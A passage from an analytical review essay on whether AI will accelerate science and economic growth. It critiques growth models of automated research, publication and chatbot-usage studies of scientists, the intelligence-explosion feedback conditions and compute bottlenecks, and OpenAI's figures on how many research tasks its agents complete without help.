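A is the level of technology, measured by TFP, S is total research effort, and α sets the scale. The model sets λ to 3/4 because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, so doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by about 68 per cent. It sets β to 2.4, so each further percentage gain takes more effort as technology advances. Both values come from Bloom and colleagues. If research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, as it roughly has since 1930, technology growth settles at λ × 4% / β, or 1.25 per cent a year.

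MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast starts when AI systems together can do as much cognitive research work as all human researchers, which they think is likely within two decades. In their conservative scenario, developers can no longer increase the size of training runs, and AI does not speed up its own development. Each year, algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient and the computing power available to run AI doubles, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They calculate that total factor productivity would end the decade about 50 times as high as it began.

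To convert this into years of ordinary progress, one asks how long growth of 1.25 per cent would take to produce the same increase:

ln(50) / ln(1.0125) ≈ 3.91 / 0.0124 ≈ 315 years

The multiple of 50 comes from a numerical calculation. An exact solution of the equation, with growth starting at 1.25 per cent, gives a somewhat smaller one:

A^2.4 = 1 + 2.4 × 0.0125 × ∫₀¹⁰ 5^(0.75t) dt ≈ 4,340, so A ≈ 33

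This equals about 280 years of progress. The difference hardly affects their argument, since a century at 1.25 per cent a year multiplies TFP by only 3.5. The equation also has strongly diminishing returns, since ten million times the effort yields only a few dozen times the technology.

A more serious problem is that the equation includes only cognitive work. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments, equipment and waiting times would slow progress, so they split research effort (S) into cognitive work (C) and physical work and equipment (P), with S = C^0.7 · P^0.3. Even if P did not grow, this version would produce an eightfold rise in TFP, or about 170 years of progress in a decade.

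However, the formula for S has an elasticity of 1, so enough thinking can always make up for missing equipment. With the same split and an elasticity of 0.5, Benjamin Jones's central case, unlimited thinking could raise research effort at most 3.3-fold, because the physical 30 per cent would remain a bottleneck. Progress would then initially be at most about 2.5 times as fast as it is now. Almost all of the forecast of centuries of progress in a decade therefore depends on assuming an elasticity of 1, unless AI also multiplies laboratories and equipment.

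MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to do so eventually, through robots. They also argue that AI could plan each experiment with the equivalent of millions of years of thought, reuse old data, and replace some experiments with simulations. These arguments suggest that equipment would be used better, but do not show how much better. In a footnote, they consider what happens if AI researchers run out of work they can do in parallel and have to wait for experiments. Ten million times the effort then raises annual growth from 1.5 to 19.6 per cent. This is still more than a tenfold increase, but it does not allow for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that their case is no longer clear under that assumption. Overall, they still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

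### Feedback between sectors

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several sectors whose discoveries help one another. For instance, better chips let AI developers run more experiments, and better AI helps engineers design chips. Higher output also pays for more chips and more research. Growth explodes if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the diminishing returns to research in each sector.

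In the simplest version, this condition depends on three quantities: labour's share of income, how fast returns diminish in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI takes over. Using estimates of the first two, Davidson and colleagues find that AI would need to take over only 13 per cent of tasks in every sector for growth to become explosive, and 8 per cent to double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research has about ten times as much effect as automating one in final goods production, because returns have diminished much more slowly in chips. In one simulation where AI does all software research and 5 per cent of tasks elsewhere, the singularity comes within six years.

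The 13 per cent threshold is so low because this version has an elasticity of 1, like MacAskill and Moorhouse's split between thinking and equipment. It therefore excludes bottlenecks, which Davidson and colleagues consider an important feature of the economics of AI. But they show that growth can still explode with bottlenecks if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough.

Jones and Tonetti's model has a similar property. In their case where the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, the strength of the loop is approximately:

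Φ ≈ [0.5% + x/(1 − σ)] / 3%

The term x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines initially take over each year. With σ at 0.3, an x of 1.7 per cent gives a Φ of about 1, and an x of 4 per cent gives about 2. Bottlenecks therefore do not rule out an explosion in either model. Davidson and colleagues say their result describes what is possible, whereas Jones and Tonetti use history to estimate how fast automation will go.

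### Where the forecasts part

The forecasts largely agree that ideas are getting harder to find. Jones and Tonetti rely on Bloom and colleagues for this, as do MacAskill and Moorhouse. Davidson and colleagues use the same source along with a study of AI algorithms.

Forecasts differ greatly on how soon machines will take over the remaining tasks. If 1.7 per cent of those tasks were automated each year, it would take about 40 years to automate half of them. At 4 per cent, it would take about 17 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to handle almost all cognitive research work within two decades. The blog Bayesian Investor makes a stronger prediction, that robots will match people at general physical labour around 2030 and that the economy will grow by at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. Its main objection to Jones and Tonetti is that they fit their model to data that end between 2017 and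 2023, before general-purpose AI could have had much effect.

The objection is partly fair, because no fit to past data can anticipate a break with the past. But Bayesian Investor's dates rest on extending trends in AI performance from cognitive tasks to physical ones, which is equally uncertain. Jones and Tonetti's model can also represent the disagreement. If machines can do every task, the elasticity between human and machine tasks stops mattering and growth explodes, as Bayesian Investor argues. The formula for Φ suggests that the pace of automation deserves at least as much attention as the elasticity. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases Φ from about 1 to 1.3, while raising x from 1.7 to 4 per cent increases it to about 2.

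The evidence for strong bottlenecks comes largely from computing. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times as productive. American growth stayed at about 2 per cent a year over that period. This is good evidence that one cheap input cannot transform an economy by itself, but weaker evidence about AI that can take over most kinds of task, because the computers of the past fifty years could do only a limited range of tasks.

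MacAskill and Moorhouse respond to the concern about bottlenecks by arguing that overall progress is an average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could amount to a century of progress even if medicine stood still. This argument works for a count of discoveries, but less well for total factor productivity (TFP). They note that a sector can shrink as a share of the economy when it becomes more productive, as farming did. Its later gains then add less to TFP.

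#### Can one multiply researchers at will?

The forecast of centuries in a decade also requires that more AI research effort behaves like more researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply improvements in the algorithms by growth in the computing power that runs them, so they count a better AI system and more copies in the same unit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects to this kind of accounting because, if quantity could always replace quality, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

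The objection has less force against MacAskill and Moorhouse than it might seem, because their decade begins with AI systems that already match human experts, and copies of an expert are more useful than many beginners. MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite evidence that adding human researchers is wasteful partly because average ability declines as the profession grows, which would not happen with copies. Still, worldwide research effort rose only about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, so applying the same λ to a ten-million-fold increase extrapolates far beyond anything economists have observed.

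Computing power also limits the number of copies. Even the conservative scenario needs about a thousand times as much computing power for running AI by the end of the decade, which would require building chips and power plants. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also lists computing power for experiments and data for training as possible limits on progress in AI itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), higher output can ease such limits by paying for more computing power and data collection. The limits would ease only as fast as the rest of the economy could supply both.

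#### What Jones and Tonetti leave out

Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that Jones and Tonetti's model has nothing specific to AI. In the model, one stock of ideas improves machines at every task, whereas real firms would aim their research at the tasks holding them back. The model also has no separate stock of AI ideas, so AI cannot improve itself faster than it improves everything else.

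Jones and Tonetti's framework partly addresses both points. Firms had strong reasons to automate their most expensive tasks in the past too, and the estimated rate of 1.7 per cent already includes the effect of those efforts. The computer-sector simulation can represent unusually fast progress in AI, but only by assuming that machines improve equally fast in every sector. The model of Davidson and colleagues suits the second point better because it gives each sector its own research and its own feedback.

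Coey also suggests adding "digital workers", which developers could multiply through investment in AI. Jones and Tonetti's model already assumes that a machine that takes over a task completely replaces human labour at that task, so a digital worker would be another kind of machine. Digital workers would change the forecast only if they could do tasks that other machines cannot, or if their numbers could grow much faster than other capital. Both are possible, but the dispute would again be about how fast automation proceeds.

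Coey's suggestion that people and machines might do the same task together is harder to answer. In the model, better machines do not directly help workers with the tasks they do, and human productivity at each task grows by only 0.5 per cent a year, a figure that Jones and Tonetti say they chose by introspection. Tool-aided research often consists of such joint work, as when a scientist interprets an experiment with an AI system's help. If AI made people much better at the tasks they keep, those tasks would hold growth back less, and growth could rise without full automation. Coey admits that proposing such extensions is much easier than building a model that contains them.

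#### Growth in TFP and growth in knowledge

None of these forecasts measures scientific progress directly. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, research uses the same mix of human and machine work as the rest of the economy. They do not cover the case where AI can run a mathematics project long before it can run a kindergarten. Growth of 2.5 per cent in 2075 is therefore compatible with much faster progress in some sciences, as long as the results do little to remove bottlenecks elsewhere.

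MacAskill and Moorhouse focus on research, but they convert its results into total factor productivity (TFP) through an equation fitted to data from when humans did the research. The relation between discoveries and TFP may change when AI makes the discoveries. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed 80 years to determine as many protein structures as AlphaFold predicted in one year, but a protein structure raises TFP only if someone uses it to improve a product or process.

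## What publication and usage data show about science with AI tools

Growth models rely on assumptions about how much AI will help researchers. Publication records and usage logs show what AI has done so far, nearly all of it in tool-aided research. Scientists who use AI clearly publish more, but it is much harder to tell whether science as a whole is advancing faster.

### More papers per scientist

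The largest study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers left out computer science and mathematics because those fields develop AI methods themselves. They trained a language model on articles from AI journals and conferences, then used it to identify papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts. Experts labelled a sample by hand to check the model, which had an F1 score of 0.875 out of 1. An F1 score is high only if most of the papers the model picks out really use AI and it misses few that do.

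The classifier picked out 310,957 papers, or 0.75 per cent of the total. Most of the AI in them is older than chatbots. Common methods include support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which find patterns in data. Large language models appear only in the most recent years. The classifier also misses any use of AI that the title and abstract do not reveal, such as a chatbot that helped write the code. The study therefore mainly covers AI used to analyse data.

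Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. Their teams and careers also differed:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Junior scientists per team | 1.99 | 2.89 |
| Established scientists per team | 3.58 | 4.01 |
| Expected years before a junior scientist first leads a project | 7.33 | 8.70 |

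Junior scientists here are those who have not yet led a project. Those who used AI seem to have done well, but each AI team included almost one fewer of them. If that continued as AI took over more tasks, science would have fewer places to train the people who are supposed to direct the tools. The career advantage is also less certain than the difference in papers. Junior scientists who used AI were more likely to become project leaders, but this difference met even a lenient threshold for statistical significance (P < 0.2) in only four of the six fields.

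None of this proves that AI caused the extra papers. Well-funded groups with large datasets may be more likely to use AI and would publish more anyway. And if one paper that uses AI is enough to make a scientist an "adopter", adopters will tend to have more papers even if AI does nothing for them, because each paper is another chance to qualify. If every paper had a 1 per cent chance of using AI, a scientist with 3 papers would have a 3 per cent chance of being an adopter, and a scientist with 30 papers would have a 26 per cent chance.

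Hao and colleagues tried to address this by comparing scientists whose early careers were similar, and the advantage remained. They take this as evidence that AI itself contributes, but accept that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. The size of the advantage also depends heavily on the method. *Response to ASAP Request for Information*, by the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), cites an earlier version of the study, in which adopters published only 67 per cent more papers but became team leaders four years sooner.

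*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), the best-known study of the subject, compares the same scientists' output before and after they began using language models. Kusumegi and colleagues searched about two million preprints (papers posted before peer review) for traces of machine-written text. After the first such trace, scientists posted about a third more papers on the repository used mainly by physicists and computer scientists, and over 50% more on those for biology and social science. The gains were largest for researchers at Asian institutions who were probably not native English speakers, so much of the effect may come from easier writing.

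Comparing the same scientists before and after they start using a chatbot removes fixed differences in talent and funding, but they may start just when they have a lot to write up. On quality, Kusumegi and colleagues found that journals used to be more likely to accept papers with more complex prose, but among papers with machine-written text, more complex prose went with a lower chance of publication.

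In 2025, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology disowned a widely cited 2024 paper by one of its students on AI in a materials laboratory, so the paper is not usable as evidence here.

### Narrower topics

Even if AI does help individual scientists, they might all use it to work on the same things. Hao and colleagues measured this with a model that turns each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that each paper has a position in a 768-dimensional space and papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew batches of papers and calculated how far each batch spread:

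KE = maxᵢ ‖pᵢ − c‖, where c = (1/n) Σ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the position of paper i, n is the number of papers in the batch, and c is the batch's centre. KE, the "knowledge extent", is the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. The median KE was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers than for other papers. KE was also smaller for AI papers in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields. Because KE depends on a single outlying paper, Hao and colleagues also measured how evenly papers were distributed across topics, and found that AI papers were more concentrated.

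They conclude that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics that scientists study, but their data show only that AI papers cover a slightly narrower range than other papers. Adding an AI paper on a popular topic narrows a field only if the person who wrote it would otherwise have studied something more unusual. This may well happen, given how strongly careers seem to reward AI papers, but the comparison does not show how often. Some of the difference could also come from vocabulary, because each paper's measured position depends on the words in its title and abstract, and AI papers share terms such as "neural network" even when their subjects differ.

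The likely reason for this concentration is the availability of data. Hao and colleagues found that scientists use AI more in areas where data are abundant, and that a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority made almost no difference. A researcher can train a program to recognise skin cancer from thousands of labelled photographs, but there is often no comparable dataset for studying how a natural phenomenon began. Hao and colleagues therefore recommend AI that helps scientists collect new kinds of data as well as analyse existing data. The same recommendation would apply to autonomous research, since a system that could only reanalyse existing datasets would tend to work on the same topics.

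Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same earlier work cite each other 22 per cent less often when that work used AI. They interpret this as a "lonely crowd" around a few popular results, unlike a new field, where papers form a dense web of citations. As evidence, they point out that some papers with a common source are extremely close in content, yet neither cites the other, which suggests that researchers were duplicating work without knowing it.

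But at least part of the 22 per cent may have a less worrying explanation. Scientists in many fields can use the same AI method, and a cardiologist who applies it has little reason to cite a geologist who did the same. The papers that cite an AI paper cover slightly more ground, by 3.46 per cent, than those that cite a non-AI paper, as one would expect if AI papers often supply tools for others to use.

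Hao and colleagues acknowledge that concentration can also be useful. Several groups working on one problem can check each other's results and reach a practical solution sooner. But a field may settle for the best explanation it can easily find and stop looking for a better one elsewhere.

### What scientists ask chatbots to do

AI companies' usage logs show more than publication data about how people and AI divide the work. OpenAI estimated in *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) that about 1.3 million people a week, including students and engineers as well as researchers, sent ChatGPT messages on advanced science and mathematics. They sent 8.4 million messages in all, or six to seven each, and most of them used it for occasional help.

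OpenAI also produced the most detailed study of how scientists use a chatbot. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a free ChatGPT plan for researchers. All three work for OpenAI, one as a paid contractor, and the study has not been peer reviewed. Software sorted the messages by activity, and nobody on the team read them. Outside researchers said this protects privacy but prevents people from checking the sorting, according to 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a Chinese account of *Nature*'s coverage.

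Reading and learning made up 28 per cent of the average scientist's ChatGPT messages, and writing and communication made up 27 per cent, according to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. The article also reports that 68 per cent of the scientists sent at least three messages to explore or refine research ideas.

In those messages about ideas, people usually supplied the starting point:

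| What the scientist asked for | Share of messages about ideas |
|---|---|
| To refine an idea the scientist already had | about 36% |
| Help with a specific question the scientist supplied | about 35% |
| To propose research questions | about 23% |
| Unclassified | about 6% |

Liao and colleagues found that scientists' use of ChatGPT changed as a project developed. Those who were still exploring often asked it what to investigate, but once they had a particular question, they typically brought their own idea and asked for improvements or criticism. Such research is still tool-aided, but AI already has some influence on the choice of question, the step that seemed hardest to automate in the yeast project. Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant whom Xu quotes, worries that scientists who take ideas from AI will converge on the same fashionable topics. Liao told *Nature* that nobody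 yet knows how many of the AI's ideas end up in papers.

Scientists followed up on about a third of their requests to ChatGPT by asking for clarification, checks or changes. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when a request needed more expertise. The follow-up rate is not a reliable measure of how often they checked the output, because scientists can run code or look up references without telling ChatGPT, and some follow-ups are not about accuracy. Writing had the highest rate, at 38 per cent, and many of those follow-ups may have been about style. A survey of 251 of the scientists gives better evidence on checking. About 45 per cent said the time they spent checking and correcting output was a problem, making it the most common complaint.

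#### How much time AI saves

The survey also asked how long the same work, at the same quality, would take without AI. Respondents said it would take about 1.9 times as long on average, with 2.83 times for research software and 1.35 times for research administration. These are guesses by people who chose to join an AI programme. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville told *Nature* that people are bad at judging their own productivity, especially AI enthusiasts.

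A Google-led study, *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), suggests a smaller effect on the whole working week. The more than 600 scientists surveyed reported saving just under 7 hours a week and spending most of that time on more research. Someone who now does in 40 hours what used to take 47 works about 1.2 times as fast. The two surveys are compatible if the factor of 1.9 applies only to work done with AI. About 15 hours of work would then take 8, and the rest of the week would not change.

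This pattern fits Benjamin Jones's task model, as does the growing backlog of untested hypotheses that scientists reported in the Google survey. Coding and analysis had become faster, while physical experiments, where AI gives limited help, had not. The same scientists reported more insights from other fields, but also a shift towards safer questions. Google had no interest in finding that shift, which is consistent with the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found.

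Expectations for the future are higher. Liao and colleagues found that 98 per cent of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. When OpenAI asked about an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, half of respondents expected it to take four to seven years with AI. That is 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast, a range that includes Jones's limit of 2.25 for perfect tools that take over no further tasks. Another 22 per cent expected the discovery within three years. That share was 31 per cent in mathematics and statistics and 10 per cent in engineering, where more of the work is physical.

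A randomized experiment could replace some of this guesswork. OpenAI plans to give the next free places to the first 50,000 eligible applicants and two collaborators each. If it chose among eligible applicants at random instead, researchers could compare the later work of those who got access with that of similar applicants who did not.

### Could faster production slow progress?

If AI does save scientists time, they may spend that time mainly on writing more papers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Could AI slow science?* that this could slow progress. They describe a "production-progress paradox", in which the number of papers has grown enormously while progress has stayed constant or slowed. They think overproduction is one cause of the slowdown, and that AI would widen the gap by making papers easier to produce. They compare this to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll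 booth.

The growth in papers is well documented. Scientists published about 500 times as many in 2015 as in 1900.

The claim about progress is harder to establish. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study by Park and colleagues, who call a paper "disruptive" if later papers cite it without also citing its sources. They found that such papers have become a smaller share of the total. In a survey by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen covering Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s, scientists rated the earlier ones about as important as the later ones. Matt Clancy, who writes about research on science, found that Nobel committees increasingly reward older work. In 1970, 90 per cent of the prizewinning discoveries had been published in the previous 20 years, compared with 50 per cent in 2015.

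Narayanan and Kapoor admit that each measure has flaws. Citation habits have changed, and the disruption measure does not classify AlphaFold as disruptive. Longer waits for a Nobel Prize may mean only that committees take longer to recognise good work. More fundamentally, most of this evidence concerns progress per paper or per researcher. Park and colleagues found that the total number of breakthroughs stayed roughly constant. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the decline in progress relative to inputs is much clearer than any decline in total progress.

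Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the fall in progress per paper to limits on how much scientists can read. When a field produces too many papers, readers fall back on the famous ones and overlook unusual new work. Chu and Evans found this pattern in large fields, where a flood of papers kept the most-cited ones at the top. Universities make this worse by counting papers when they hire and promote, which discourages scientists from spending years on a risky idea that may produce only one paper.

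The main rival explanation is that ideas are getting harder to find. Narayanan and Kapoor think this can explain little, because new fields such as genetics and computer science keep supplying easy problems. But new fields can open up while each advance within a field takes more research effort, as has happened with computer chips. Extra research effort from AI would help if ideas are getting harder to find, but it would make matters worse if overproduction is the cause. Both explanations could be true, and none of the evidence Narayanan and Kapoor cite measures how much each contributes.

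AI might also relieve the shortage of attention, since it can read far more papers than a person can. Kusumegi and colleagues found that people who searched the literature with an AI chatbot reached newer and less-cited work than those who used an ordinary search engine. This is a serious reason to doubt Narayanan and Kapoor's concern that AI will direct even more attention to famous papers, as Google Scholar seems to have done. Which effect is stronger may depend on how developers design the search tools.

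Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI spreads errors, whatever the cause of the slowdown. They have collected mistakes in the use of machine learning from more than 600 papers in 30 fields. A typical mistake is testing a program on data used to train it, which makes it look more accurate than it is. Another review found that none of more than 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI had produced a clinically useful tool. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that accurate predictions can create an illusion of understanding by keeping a false theory in use, as they did for centuries with Earth-centred astronomy.

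The error counts come from targeted searches for errors, mostly in work that predates chatbots, so they don't measure the error rate of current research. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI can also find mistakes, and projects such as Black Spatula already use it to check published papers for them. Whether AI adds more errors than it removes will depend partly on whether anyone rewards scientists for checking. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, a University of Copenhagen ethicist quoted by 许, says most journals require authors to disclose that AI helped them write, but few do.

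The argument is strongest in fields where other scientists' opinions decide what counts as a success, and weaker in fields that have an outside test. A drug company gains nothing from a candidate that fails in trials, however many papers describe it, and a weather forecast can be checked against the next day's weather. In those fields, producing more candidates leads to more progress as long as they can be tested fast enough.

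The argument also depends on features of human science that autonomous research might not share. An AI system could read everything other systems had written, and it would not need a permanent job. But people would still decide what to fund, and if they judged an AI laboratory by its number of papers, the laboratory could overproduce them far more than any university department could.

### The load on peer review

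Peer reviewers have a fixed amount of attention to divide among the extra papers. Submissions to AI conferences have grown tenfold since 2015, according to Kapoor and Narayanan, though much of this growth came before chatbots could write a passable paper. If each paper needs three reviews, a conference that grows from 1,000 submissions to 10,000 needs 30,000 reviews instead of 3,000.

Economics journals are preparing for the same problem. In July 2026, about one in four National Bureau of Economic Research working papers contained AI-assisted writing, according to an analysis by Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham of Yale reported in Hindustan Times' *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?*. The *Journal of Political Economy* will raise its submission fee to as much as $500 in 2027 to discourage low-quality papers. A fee reduces submissions, but it also discourages good authors with little money,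 including some of those who benefit most from language models' help with English.

Editors and reviewers could once screen papers quickly by treating clumsy prose as a warning and fluent, complex prose as a sign of care. Because of the reversal that Kusumegi and colleagues found, this shortcut no longer works, and reviewers have to examine the substance of papers they might previously have rejected at a glance.

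Some scientists also use AI for peer review. 许 reports that more than a quarter of the scientists in the OpenAI study used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts. Many journals restrict or forbid AI in peer review, but the figure may include scientists checking their own drafts, so it does not show how many broke a journal's rules.

Research agents could greatly increase the work of reviewing papers. David Yanagizawa-Drott, an economist at the University of Zurich, runs a programme in which AI agents use public data to evaluate government policies and write up the results. He and a colleague had an AI verifier check 1,000 of these papers. It found errors in all of them and severe errors in 842, in some cases invalidating the main result. *The Economist* and the verification company Refine used several AI models and a brief human review to check 100 papers that leading economics journals had accepted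 in 2026. They found a grave error in about one in ten.

The two exercises used different methods, so the gap between 84 and 10 per cent is only a rough guide. The journals had also rejected most of the papers they received, whereas nobody had filtered the agents' output. Even so, if fewer than one in six of the agents' papers is free of severe errors, a reader would be unwise to rely on one picked at random, and the main effort in using this research is finding the good ones.

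AI verifiers could reduce that burden, but they also create work. Refine's exercise flagged 4,158 possible problems in 100 papers, about 42 per paper. Most were questions of interpretation or small inconsistencies, and someone has to decide which problems matter. Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University found a similar limit in economic theory, where AI made it easier to check a suspected flaw but could not reliably replace the human judgement that located it.

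## AI systems doing AI research: measured performance and feedback

AI companies can measure how AI affects their own research better than anyone can measure its effect on research in biology or economics. Most of the work happens on computers, so a company can record which tasks its researchers give to an agent, how long the agent runs and often whether the result works. The research also produces better AI systems, which can then do more of the research. The companies' records can therefore help show how much research AI can do alone and whether this feedback has begun to accelerate AI progress.

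### The condition for acceleration

If an AI company's systems do research on a fixed number of chips and make their software twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research. But ideas get harder to find in AI research too. Researchers have already removed duplicated text from training data, for example, and corrected the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Research therefore speeds up only if each doubling of effort improves the software enough to allow the next doubling.

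In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI expresses this condition as a rate of return, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If the return is 1, each doubling of effort takes as long as the one before. Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07, which makes each doubling about 5 per cent shorter than the last. If AI did all the research and the first doubling took a year, research would in theory become infinitely fast after about 21 years. With a return of 2.5, near the top of his range, this would happen after about a year and a half. With a return of 0.45, at the bottom, each doubling would take almost 50 per cent longer than the last.

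The estimate of 1.07 is the ratio of two annual growth rates:

efficiency return = growth in efficiency / growth in research effort ≈ 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

These logarithmic rates mean that AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the staff of the leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. The calculation attributes the whole efficiency gain to the extra staff, although the companies' computing power also grew in those years. If even a tenth of the gain came from more chips, the return on extra researchers alone would be below 1.

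Tasks that people still have to do eventually hold up the rest, as in Benjamin Jones's model, so AI has to keep taking over new tasks as well as become more efficient. To estimate how fast AI takes over tasks, Tadepalli uses the "time horizon" published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50 per cent success rate. On METR's tasks, it has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of this growth to better software and assumes that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. The return from automating new tasks is then 3.45, well above the threshold.

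Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, varying his inputs within ranges that cover the published evidence. The loop kept accelerating in 49 per cent of them. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too noisy to estimate that probability. The result depends mainly on how fast software efficiency grows, and published estimates of that differ by a factor of about ten. The loop kept accelerating in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

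Each round of the loop also takes time, because developers have to train and test a new model before it can help build the next. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the "generation time". If every round takes six months, AI cannot become infinitely capable by any particular date, however much each round adds. If the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the last, developers would complete infinitely many rounds in a year (6 + 3 + 1.5 months and so on), and even a fixed gain per round would add up without limit. In practice something would stop the rounds getting shorter, and Ord expects the fastest period of growth to end around then.

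Ord also questions the equations that produce such dates. Like the simple growth equation with the exponent Φ, they usually make AI capability A improve at a rate proportional to some power of A, so they have nothing between exponential growth and a singularity. But other equations do. If A improves at the rate f(A), the time it takes to become infinite is:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from today's level of A to infinity

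For f(A) = A·log(A), this integral has no finite value. Growth is then faster than any exponential but does not reach infinity in finite time, so AI could progress explosively without a singularity. The 21-year estimate above assumes a power law, and a slightly different equation might give no date.

### Computing power for experiments

In Tadepalli's model, chips are needed only to run the AI researchers. But researchers also need chips for experiments, because the way to find out whether a new training method works is to train a model with it. A company that gained a million AI researchers and no extra chips might have far more ideas than it could test. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, include this limit in their idea production function:

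Ȧ = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the computing power available for experiments, and L is the work of human and AI researchers. The function F combines K and L, and θ and λ work like ζ and λ in the earlier models. The outcome depends mainly on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research work. If σ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, and an explosion is at least possible. If σ is below 1, the experiments limit useful research, however many researchers there are. An explosion would then require φ to be above 1, so that each advance makes the next one proportionally easier. Whitfill and Wu find a φ above 1 implausible, because even a fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion.

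They estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that time. A company that can easily replace researchers' work with computing should respond by using much more computing per researcher, and these companies did. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which suggested that the bottleneck is weak.

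However, the best models also grew, so an experiment close to their size needed more computing power every year. When Whitfill and Wu replaced raw computing power with the number of such experiments a company could run, they got an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

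Neither estimate is secure, since both come from 27 observations of four companies. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on computing power for experiments, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a 2024 press report about OpenAI. This assumption matters most for the second estimate, where it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. On the other hand, adjusting for the size of training runs completely changed the first estimate, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right measure.

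Small experiments can partly get around the limit on computing power. If researchers can predict how a method will work in a large model from a test a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many tests on the same chips. Human researchers already make such predictions, so this would strengthen the feedback loop only if AI learned to make them from smaller tests than people can.

OpenAI's own records suggest that computing power is scarce. In August 2026 the company restricted experiments with its new model, GPT-6 Astra, for security reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that in the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59 per cent. Researchers made up about 85 per cent of the drop by shifting work to other models, so they evidently had other experiments waiting.

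A later survey of 101 OpenAI research staff supports the same conclusion. They were asked what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents, and the median answers were 40 per cent of their team's staff or 30 per cent of its computing power, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Taken literally, this means that losing 30 per cent of the computing power would be as bad as losing 40 per cent of the staff. The question was hypothetical, but respondents made directly the kind of comparison that Whitfill and Wu had to infer from wages and prices.

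### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of its agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

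A second report followed on 18 November, also called *Research acceleration* but subtitled *The jagged frontier*, in which OpenAI looks at where agents still perform unevenly. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) gives the main results. Between March and October, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23 to 46 per cent. For four-to-eight-hour tasks it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success varied greatly with the kind of work:

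| Kind of work | Tasks completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments in which to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

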